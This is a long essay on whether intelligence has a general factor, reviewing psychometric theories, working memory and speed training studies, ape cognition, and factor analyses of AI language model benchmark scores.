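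Suppose a person meets the executive demands of a typical item 80% of the time, the spatial demands 60% of the time and the verbal demands 90% of the time. This person gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of spatial items right and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of verbal ones. With perfect executive processes, the scores would rise by a quarter, to 60% and 90%. Even executive processes 20 standard deviations above average could not raise them further on these items. Such processes would help more on harder items, but someone with ordinary spatial processes would also fail the spatial part of those more often. Perfect spatial processes, by contrast, would raise the spatial score to 80% and leave the verbal score at 72%.

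A bottleneck can also be invisible in data from people. Kovacs and Conway describe a reasoning puzzle made of coloured triangles. Solving it takes colour vision, but differences in colour vision don't explain differences in scores, because nearly everyone sees the colours well enough. A completely colour-blind person who had worked out the rest of the puzzle would still have to guess between three answers.

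Correlations between people's test scores can only reveal processes in which people differ. If the tests also depend on something that every person has, the correlations won't show it, and a machine may lack it. An engineer who improved only the abilities that distinguish clever people from average ones could therefore miss what most limits the machine.

### Evidence for and against

More correlations between test scores are unlikely to settle which explanation is right. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit Thomson's model to test scores, and concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Van der Maas and colleagues add that in some simple cases mutualism also implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, tentatively suggests looking at the shape of the data instead. If there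 are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas Thomson's large pool of elements may impose no such limit.

Some brain injuries impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, and others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used one general ability for both. This is a strong argument against a single ability, but a weaker one against a common cause, such as the quality of nerve fibres throughout the brain. A stroke can destroy one region without affecting the fibres elsewhere. Brain damage was also an old objection to Thomson, because if every test drew at random on elements from all over the brain, damage to any part of it should impair everything slightly.

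Some brain regions matter more than others for fluid reasoning. Kovacs and Conway cite a study of patients in which an amount of damage that would lower IQ by 1 point elsewhere lowered it by 6.5 points in certain frontal and parietal regions. Each of these regions contributed separately, which suggests several limiting processes rather than one.

The search for a physical common cause has had modest results. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, looks promising but explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor, *g*. Scores on very simple mental tasks each correlate with IQ at less than 0.30 and hardly correlate with one another, yet together they explain a substantial part of *g*. This pattern is easier to explain if *g* has several independent sources.

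Supporters of a common cause can point to evidence from genetics and the brain, but this evidence also fits mutualism. Gottfredson notes that the genetic influences on *g* account for nearly all of the genetic influence on broad abilities such as memory and spatial visualisation. No single gene variant has more than a tiny effect, and the brain differences that go with *g* are spread throughout the brain. Under mutualism, a gene that affected only one K in the equation above would still influence all 16 abilities, because each ability helps the rest.

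The best evidence for mutualism comes from how abilities develop. In a 1949 study, children's test results in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their results at 18. This fits the mutualism model, in which an ability's final level doesn't depend on where it started or how fast it grew. But tests for infants may measure different things from tests for 18-year-olds. Stronger evidence comes from studies that tracked the same people's vocabulary and reasoning with visual patterns over time. People with larger vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better went on to gain more vocabulary. A common cause alone doesn't predict that each ability would help forecast gains in the other. These studies are still weaker evidence than an experiment that raised one ability and measured the effect on the other.

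The case for bottlenecks draws on experiments by the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues, in which people watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen, reading out the letters on one side and ignoring the other side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant "watch the right side" and a minus sign meant "watch the left". Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid reasoning failed to follow the sign, while hardly anyone who scored above average failed. People who failed could still repeat the instruction correctly afterwards, and they performed normally when the experimenters pointed out each mistake, so they had understood the rule but weren't keeping it active.

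Above-average people almost never failed at this task, so a superhuman version of whatever process keeps an instruction active would barely help them with it. But more complicated instructions made failures more common, even when the task itself was no harder to carry out, so the same process might help much more with a plan that has hundreds of conditions.

Other evidence fits this account. The correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning was 0.72 in one review and 0.85 in another, far higher than for very simple tasks. Working memory tests correlate better with reasoning when people must control their attention as well as store information. People's slowest reactions also predict their *g* much better than their fastest ones, as we would expect if lapses of attention are the problem. One study found no such pattern among people in the top 1% of ability, perhaps because they have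 few lapses.

Process overlap theory can also explain why the general factor often accounts for more of the variance among people of lower ability. When many people fail at the executive part of an item, their separate strengths in language or spatial thinking have less effect on their scores. However, van der Maas and colleagues offer their own explanation of the same finding, so it doesn't favor either theory.

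The four accounts are compatible. Kovacs and Conway say that overlap is probably not the only source of the correlations, and their model allows both white matter and mutualism to contribute. The evidence is strongest against a single ability that people use for every task. A mixture seems most likely, in which case no single number can describe how far a gain in one component would spread.

### One general factor or two?

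Different batteries of tests yield almost the same general factor, which suggests that there is only one. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are two. It starts from two findings that seem to conflict. When researchers group tests into broad abilities, fluid reasoning is closest to *g* and sometimes indistinguishable from it. But among individual tests, those of vocabulary and other learned knowledge tend to correlate most strongly with *g*.

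Both findings can be true at once. In this kind of model, a test's correlation with *g* is its correlation with the broad ability it measures, multiplied by that ability's correlation with *g*. As an invented example, suppose reasoning tests correlate at 0.65 with fluid reasoning, which correlates perfectly with *g*. Their correlation with *g* is then 0.65. If vocabulary tests correlate at 0.85 with learned knowledge, and learned knowledge correlates at 0.85 with *g*, their correlation with *g* is higher, at 0.72. This arithmetic doesn't explain why tests of knowledge would measure *g* so well if *g* is really the ability to reason without that knowledge.

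One answer is that people use their reasoning ability to learn, so their knowledge reflects how well they reason. Sarraf and colleagues reply that there is little direct evidence for this, and that perhaps the most thorough test of the idea didn't support it. They propose instead that there are two general factors. One is a real cause that acts from the top down, mainly through fluid reasoning. The other is only a summary of the quality of many separate systems that people need for learning, and has no effects of its own.

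They combined results from four large genetic studies and found that genes had larger direct effects on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning. They describe this as a weak but detectable sign of a second general factor. That is modest support for such a specific theory, since the result could also mean that knowledge tests depend on several narrower abilities. If they are right, though, two people with the same overall score could differ greatly in how much they could improve. Strengthening the top-down cause would improve many abilities together, while strengthening one of the separate systems would do much less.

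### Do other animals have a general factor?

If a general factor were a basic feature of minds, other species might have one too. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. The tasks covered social understanding, judging quantities, executive function and drawing inferences. In some, the apes had to follow a person's attention or understand a communicative cue, and in another, remember where they had already searched for food.

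Differences between individual apes were mostly stable, and predicted performance better than group-level characteristics or passing circumstances did. The researchers then added results from other tasks the same apes had done. The nonsocial tasks correlated substantially and positively with one another. The social tasks didn't correlate with the nonsocial ones, or even with each other.

People show a different pattern, in which all the correlations are positive. The ape results suggest that, in apes, tasks about objects and quantities share something that social tasks don't use. That would be hard to explain with a single cause of all ability. Shared elements or executive bottlenecks could explain it more easily, because either could affect some tasks and not others.

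But with only 48 animals, a conventional significance test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed weak links between the social tasks. Bohn also said in the Association for Psychological Science article *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that researchers have no tests built specifically to measure the different parts of ape cognition. A task that measures social understanding badly would correlate only weakly with other tasks, however an ape's mind is structured.

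Biologists who study animal intelligence also ask whether species that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. This could be true even if individuals within each species showed no general factor. Natural selection might have improved memory, learning and problem-solving together in one lineage because its way of life required all three, without any of them causing the others to improve.

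Comparing a person with a machine is more like comparing two species than two pupils in a class. Training that rewarded many abilities could improve them together, as natural selection might, even if the machine had no common cause, shared elements or bottlenecks like those in a human brain.

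## Would more working memory or faster thinking improve everything?

People with more working memory or faster processing speed reason better on average, but when researchers have tried to increase either one, reasoning has improved little or not at all. Increasing them could plausibly have improved everything else, because most hard tasks require people to keep several things in mind at once, and most go better with more time to think.

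### How closely memory and speed go with reasoning

In 1990, the psychologists Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning in four samples of people. They concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working memory capacity. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues point out in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) that the two sets of tests overlapped. In one reasoning problem, people had to calculate the average workday of someone who had worked 16½ hours in five days, and in one working memory test they had to calculate 8 ÷ 4, so anyone good at arithmetic had an advantage in both.

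Later estimates vary widely. In 2005, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which here is less than 25%. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and got a correlation of 0.85, or 72% shared variance.

Much of this gap could come from measurement error. Ackerman's figure is an average of correlations between individual tests, while Oberauer's is an estimate for the abilities behind the tests. Suppose each test correlates at 0.75 with the ability it measures, and the two abilities correlate at 0.85. The tests will then correlate at

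0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.48.

So both figures could be right. Oberauer and colleagues also agreed with Ackerman that working memory and reasoning are not the same thing.

How strongly processing speed is related to intelligence depends on the task. Kovacs and Conway note that scores on very simple tasks, such as reaction-time tests, each correlate with IQ at less than 0.30. But when Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn measured the speed of brain responses in more complex mental processes, it accounted for up to 80% of the variance in intelligence. *Binet's Error* describes the theory that made such findings attractive, which is that people seem to be running the same program, because everyone gets very easy tasks right, and the cleverer ones have faster processors.

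Working memory could limit reasoning without mattering most for the hardest problems. Several teams looked for a stronger link with working memory on harder items in Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a 3 × 3 design. Most didn't find one, and some concluded that working memory was not the cause of good reasoning. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020), in *Intelligence Test Items varying in Difficulty cannot be used*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They simulated groups of 250 people answering 17 items, with every answer depending on the same ability. As the items got harder, their correlation with that ability could rise, fall or stay the same. The correlation was highest when an item's difficulty matched the group's average ability, because an item that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong can't be used to distinguish between people.

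### Simulating more than three causes

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala explains how a larger working memory could help. Experts often simulate unfamiliar situations in their heads. A firefighter might picture the force a rescue harness would put on a person's body if it were attached in different places. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, these simulations tend to be limited to about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. Klein suspects that working memory sets the limit.

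One of Klein's experts, a professor, simulated how the Polish economy would change as the country gave up socialism. He used three factors (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate), and his predictions were fairly accurate. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, did not run a simulation, and mostly relied on their political leanings.

Sotala argues that an AI with a larger working memory could run much larger simulations than people can. Computer models already include thousands or tens of thousands of variables, although combining many kinds of knowledge in one simulation would probably take far more computing power than today's models use. The AI's simulations could also be explicit, so it could find and correct the part that went wrong. People find this difficult, and even the best performers in forecasting tournaments sometimes rely on a general feeling.

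The Polish example also suggests a limit to this argument. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would close more unproductive factories. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution to the next model as another variable, but the professor had already wondered whether the government would have the courage to close the factories. He misjudged how it would behave, and a larger working memory would not have corrected that mistake.

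Larger simulations also require more knowledge. Three factors form three pairs, ten form 45, and a thousand form 499,500. Many of those pairs won't matter, but the simulator has to know which ones do and how the factors in them interact. A mind with an enormous working memory but little knowledge of economics could hold a very detailed model of Poland that was still wrong. Sotala accepts that an AI would need to learn many patterns before it could use such large simulations.

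Sotala also warns that human working memory is not like the memory chips in a computer. If engineers simulated a human brain on a computer, adding chips would not help the simulated person remember a longer phone number. People may differ in working memory because some are better at telling relevant information from irrelevant information, which could depend on how their brain networks are organised. Consistent with this, Hagemann and colleagues note that repeating digits backwards is almost twice as good a measure of intelligence as repeating them forwards, although both require people to store the digits. Engineers might therefore have to redesign a mind to improve its working memory in a useful way.

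### Making people faster

Nicotine slightly speeds up people's reactions, so it can be used to test whether speed itself improves reasoning. In *Faster, but not smarter*, a double-blind study, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another. The figures here come from *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract of the study. The 47 participants memorised a short list and then decided whether an item shown afterwards was on it. With nicotine they reacted faster, and the P3, a brain signal that typically appears about a third of a second or more after a stimulus, came sooner. Nicotine explained 8% of the variance in reaction times and 12% of the variance in the timing of the P3. It had no significant effect on intelligence test scores.

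Schubert and colleagues conclude that these results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggest that structural properties of the brain affect both.

I don't think the numbers support such a firm conclusion. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 5% of the variance in intelligence scores, not far below the 8% for reaction times. The p-value was 0.078, so an effect at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if nicotine did nothing.

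A small increase in speed should also have only a small effect on intelligence. Suppose nicotine made people 0.3 standard deviations faster, and suppose speed correlates with intelligence at 0.3 entirely because being faster makes people more intelligent. The expected gain in intelligence would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations, or about 1.4 IQ points. If each person were tested with and without nicotine, and the two scores correlated at 0.8, an experiment with 47 people would detect a gain of that size only about one time in six.

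In an earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, people did score higher on Raven's matrices in a session when they smoked than in one when they didn't. But people usually know whether they are smoking, and regular smokers may think less clearly when they can't smoke. We can't learn much from either experiment about a mind that thinks a hundred times faster than ours.

### Taking working memory away

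Reducing people's working memory is easier than increasing it. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 students solve Raven's matrices while a metronome ticked once a second. One group had to say a random digit on every beat, which takes constant attention because people easily slip into patterns. A second group repeatedly counted from one to four, a third pressed four keys in turn, and a fourth ignored the metronome. The students who produced random digits solved fewer puzzles, and this difference explained 15% of the variance in scores. Counting and pressing keys made no detectable difference.

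They then repeated the experiment on 60 other students, with tests of working memory in place of the puzzles. This time the extra tasks explained 40% of the variance. If reasoning were only working memory, the extra tasks should have lowered scores on both by about the same amount. The percentages are rough, since each group in the first experiment had only 15 students. But the two results together are good evidence that people use working memory when they reason, along with other things.

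Findings that people perform worse when they lose working memory are not evidence that extra working memory would help. A task may require a certain amount of working memory without benefiting from more.

### Training working memory

Most attempts to enlarge working memory use some version of the *n*-back task. In the dual version, people typically watch a square jump around a grid while they listen to a series of letters. They have to respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier, and the program raises *n* as they improve.

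In a study by the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, people practised this for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. Afterwards they did better on an intelligence test than people who hadn't trained, and those who trained for longer gained more. Training explained 7% of the variance. If the effect was real, a few hours of practice had produced far transfer.

But the control group was passive: its members took the tests twice and did nothing in between. People who have spent weeks on brain training may expect to do better the second time and try harder. An active control group spends the same time on another activity, which makes the comparison fairer. Hagemann and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the active controls practised searching for things on a screen. After 20 sessions, the *n*-back group was much better at *n*-back but had gained no more than the other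 groups on tests of intelligence. The *n*-back group's average score fell on six of the eight tests of fluid reasoning.

Hagemann and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 87 training studies. The gains below are in standard deviations, relative to control groups.

| What people were tested on | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | about 0.8 |
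| Other tests of working memory | about 0.3 |
| Verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic | less than 0.1 |

The choice of control group can change the result a lot. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* cites two earlier meta-analyses of *n*-back training. In one, the average gain in nonverbal ability was 0.15 compared with active controls and 0.26 compared with passive ones. In the other, the figures were 0.06 and 0.44. The paper's own trial included both kinds of control group, and they performed similarly. Six weeks of training led to neither near nor far transfer.

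Gobet and Sala combined meta-analyses covering 21,968 people and found no far transfer, but control groups matter to this finding too. Before they corrected for control groups and unpublished results, the average effect was 0.12, with a range from 0.04 for video games for older adults to 0.19 for music. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance, so the kind of training didn't seem to matter.

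The newest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more encouraging. It compared two kinds of training across 55 studies of healthy people. In span training, people practise recalling longer and longer lists. In updating training, which includes *n*-back, they keep replacing old items in memory with new ones. Updating training improved performance on span tests by 0.18 standard deviations, while span training improved updating by only 0.05. On other tests, such as speed, mathematics and intelligence, the gains were 0.12 after updating training and 0.01 after span training.

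These results suggest that practice at manipulating information carries over to other tasks more than practice at storing it does, although the difference on the other tests was not quite significant. I would not put much weight on the 0.12. It is the same as Gobet and Sala's average before correction, and Fu and colleagues accepted studies with any kind of control group, so people's expectations could explain some or all of it.

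### What a year of school improves

School lasts much longer than any course of brain training, and it does raise test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education added about 1 to 5 IQ points. The gains persisted across people's lives and appeared in every broad category of ability.

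Some of the evidence comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Areas made the change at different times, more or less at random, so researchers could compare otherwise similar men. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) report in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* that each additional year of schooling raised the men's IQ at age 19 by an estimated 3.7 points.

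The size of the gain depends on the stage of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* quotes estimates of 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for a year of higher education. The estimate for higher education is the least certain. Researchers can try to estimate the effect by comparing people who had the same test scores when they were younger, but no test is perfectly reliable. Suppose people who go to university were already 10 points ahead. If the early test has a reliability of 0.9, adjusting for its scores removes only 9 of those points, and the remaining point looks like an effect of university.

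Schooling could raise scores by improving the general factor, which would lift every ability that depends on it, or by improving particular skills. Ritchie and colleagues tried to find out which, using a group of 1,091 people from in and around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test at the age of 11, and they took ten tests at about 70. The researchers allowed for the scores at 11 and then compared three models:

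- Schooling improves the general factor, and only through it the test scores.
- Schooling improves the general factor and also improves some test scores directly.
- Schooling improves some test scores directly and leaves the general factor alone.

All three models fitted the data well, but the one with only direct effects fitted best. In that model, schooling had its strongest link with a memory test called Logical Memory, and weaker links with six other tests. It had no link with the three tests in the group that mainly measure working memory, which were repeating digits backwards, putting letters and numbers in order, and remembering a series of locations. An earlier analysis of the same people had also found no significant link between schooling and simple measures of speed.

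This is only one group of people, and those who stay at school longer may differ from the rest in ways that a test at 11 doesn't detect. Still, the result suggests that people can become better at many things while their working memory and speed stay much the same. The gains may be broad because school teaches reading, arithmetic, facts and ways of tackling problems, whereas an *n*-back program teaches only the *n*-back task. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* adds that school might also improve reasoning on unfamiliar problems, for example by teaching better strategies.

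### Why training can fail despite a strong correlation

Working memory may accompany good reasoning without limiting it, because something else improves both. Well-organised brain networks, for example, might help people both remember digits and solve puzzles. The ability to ignore irrelevant information could also help with both, in which case it would be a mistake to think of working memory as a store that needs more room.

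Training may raise scores on memory tests without enlarging the capacity behind them. Someone who learns to see 1, 9, 1, 4 as the year 1914 will remember longer lists of digits, but not longer lists of colours. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* mentions narrow strategies like this as one explanation for the lack of far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones. Another is that the untrained tasks also depend on other abilities, which people would have to train as well.

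In the meta-analysis of 87 studies, people gained about 0.3 standard deviations on memory tests they hadn't practised. If their working memory capacity grew by the same amount, and if capacity correlates with reasoning at 0.85 entirely because it causes people to reason well, their scores on reasoning tests should have risen by 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26 standard deviations. They rose by less than 0.1. So either capacity grew by less than the memory scores did, or reasoning depends on capacity less than the correlation suggests.

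The figures from Fu and colleagues are harder to interpret. After updating training, the same calculation gives 0.18 × 0.85, or about 0.15, which is close to the 0.12 they found for tests of other abilities. This kind of training may slightly enlarge a capacity that reasoning does depend on. Active control groups would help show whether it does.

### A mind built with more

None of the people in these studies ended up with a working memory far beyond the human range, so we can't infer from the failure of training what such a mind could do. They typically practised for perhaps ten hours, and many were adults who had already formed habits suited to a small working memory. People do long division one digit at a time and break plans into short lists because they can't hold everything in mind at once. A mind that had always been able to hold a hundred things could learn methods that no human has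 had reason to invent.

A mind with more working memory might also gain less than we would expect. If process overlap theory is right, some other process would soon limit its performance. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used* describes an influential analysis of Raven's matrices, in which the people who did well could manage more goals and rules at once, but were also better at working out abstract relations. More working memory would help people manage the rules, but would not necessarily help them discover the rules in the first place.

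A large increase in speed is easier to think about because, if nothing else changes, a faster mind is the same mind with more time. At a thousand times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

The benefit of faster thinking depends on the task. A proofreader who worked a thousand times faster could check a thousand times as many pages. But suppose a chess player considers ten possible moves at every turn. Looking one move further ahead takes ten times as long, so a player who thinks a thousand times faster can look only three moves further. Faster thinking doesn't help at all with finding out a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out just by thinking. And a scientist who thinks faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

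### Context windows and thinking time

Engineers can already change rough equivalents of working memory and speed in AI language models. The nearest thing to working memory is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). By 2025, several models had windows of a million tokens, a roughly 500-fold increase that no one has achieved in a person's working memory.

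Even when everything fits in the context window, the model still has to find what matters and put it together. A larger window should help most when the main difficulty is fitting the material in, as in finding one clause in a long contract. It doesn't help with a puzzle that already fits on a page. Working out which characters in a long novel know a secret is harder, because the model must connect small clues from many chapters. Extra text can even get in the way if most of it is irrelevant, much as people with poor working memory may struggle to keep irrelevant information out.

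Developers can also give a model more time to think, usually by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by letting it make many attempts. This has worked particularly well in mathematics and programming. One reason is that solutions there are often easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If it can recognise a correct solution, its chance of finding one in 50 attempts is

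1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If it can't, it might choose the answer it reaches most often. But if it makes the same mistake on 30% of its attempts, that answer will usually be the mistake, and more attempts will make choosing the mistake more likely. Real attempts aren't independent either, because a model that has misunderstood a problem once is likely to misunderstand it again.

Extra thinking time is likely to help a model less in negotiation than in programming, unless it can simulate the other side accurately. It can test a program by running it, but it can't repeat a negotiation with different opening offers to see which one works.

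## Do AI systems that do well on one test do well on others?

An AI model that beats another on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems) will probably beat it on others. Scores on different tests are even more strongly correlated among language models than among people, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that a model is equally good at different things by human standards.

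### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, as one might analyse people's scores on a battery of tests. The tasks ranged from summarising news articles to solving school maths problems, and the correlations between them averaged 0.56. The researchers found three factors instead of a single general one, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

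Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so improving one ability might sometimes harm another. However, 29 models is a small sample for this method. Seventeen of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and some of those differed mainly in size. The three factors also fitted the data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024. Many were slightly altered copies of others, so the researchers removed the near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, history, medicine and common sense. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The researchers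 had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces the random error in its scores and so raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also all text, whereas a good intelligence test for people includes spatial problems.

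We can convert a correlation into the chance that the better of two models on one test is also the better on another. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The chance that the higher scorer of a pair on one test also scores higher on another is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 76% for 0.73. So even among these models, the one that scores higher on one test would score lower on another about a quarter of the time.

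### Newer models and harder tests

Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a table of scores from July 2026 that lists a model more than once if people can run it at different levels of effort. Of these model versions, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. This figure is not fully independent of the 75% above, because both sets of scores came from the same company, Artificial Analysis.

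Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps. If this kind of work required a distinct ability, those four should have formed their own factor, but they didn't. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one improved the predictions slightly, reducing the squared error on the four work benchmarks by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The advantage was similar for the other benchmarks, and it reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical models. The scores seem to reflect a little more than a general level of ability, but the extra part isn't a separate talent for paid work.

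Creative tasks follow the same pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in their scores. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for differences in fluid reasoning.

A model's scores on a few benchmarks can help predict scores that nobody has measured yet. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible scores. Two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the rest. With a model's scores on five benchmarks, half of their predictions for its other published scores were within about 4 points of the true figure. An error of 4 points is small compared with the gap between an old model and a new one, but it can put two leading models in the wrong order.

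*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) addresses that problem of order. Using scores on other benchmarks, the researchers correctly picked which of two recently released systems would do better on a given benchmark 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also predicted scores from two general factors, and adding a language model's estimate of how each system would do cut the squared error by 42%. The two factors therefore leave out quite a lot about how a particular system will do on a particular test, and much of what they leave out is predictable.

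### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sums up each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. They assumed that each score depends on the model and the benchmark in this way:

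score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when its capability is two units above. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

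Ho and colleagues used a single number to describe each model because it was simple, though they don't believe one number can describe a model fully. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still accounted for an average of 81% of the variance. The errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

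Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same split using principal component analysis. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its largest weights are positive, as they would be for a general ability. The second is so small that it could almost be due to chance. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively poor at interpreting video and solving very hard maths problems. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably made Claude this way on purpose.

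Half is a lower share than in most of the other studies. The benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer games, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from the scores of similar models.

### Better because they are newer

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. The small gap is some evidence that ability is general, though Epoch warns that correlations rise when the models come from a wide range of dates. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would beat the older one on almost any test.

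Age has this effect on people too. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children get older. Among children born in the same month, the correlation would mostly disappear.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that two skills of AI models are unrelated, except that companies improve each of them by 10 points a year. Companies release models at an even rate over three years, so the trend spreads each set of scores over 30 points. The variance of evenly spread values is the square of their range divided by 12:

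30² / 12 = 75.

Each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, which adds 5², or 25, to the variance. The noise in one skill is independent of the noise in the other, so only the trend makes them vary together. Their correlation is

75 / (75 + 25) = 0.75.

Among models released on the same day, the correlation between scores on different tests is zero. It is 0.25 if the releases span one year and 0.92 if they span six, although the skills themselves haven't changed.

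If there are ten such skills, all unrelated except for the trend, each pair has a correlation of 0.75, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.75)/10, or 77.5%, of the variance. Studies of real models found about the same percentages, so those percentages alone can't establish that AI models have a general ability.

Researchers can check this by removing the trend. They fit a line to each benchmark's scores over time, then test whether models that score above the line on one benchmark also do so on others. In the example, all the correlations would fall to about zero. In real data, most of the pattern remains. When Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the main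 factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and counted the prediction as a failure.

Models released on the same date can differ greatly in size (the number of parameters, or values a model learns in training), because companies often sell a large model and a cheaper, smaller one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for size in a study of 19 reasoning and language tasks. Before the adjustment, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Afterward, it was 0.48, about the same as in people, and a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

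Whether to make these adjustments depends on the question. A forecast of what next year's models will be able to do should keep the trend, because general improvement across tasks is what it needs to capture. But a study of whether getting better at programming makes models better at strategy should remove it, since both abilities could have improved only because companies worked on both. Even the adjusted correlations don't prove that one ability improves another. Some companies have more money, better data and more skilled engineers, and their models could be ahead at many things for that reason.

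### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has weakened since, as companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence is how much of the variance the first component explained on four older benchmarks in each period:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
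| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% comes from only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

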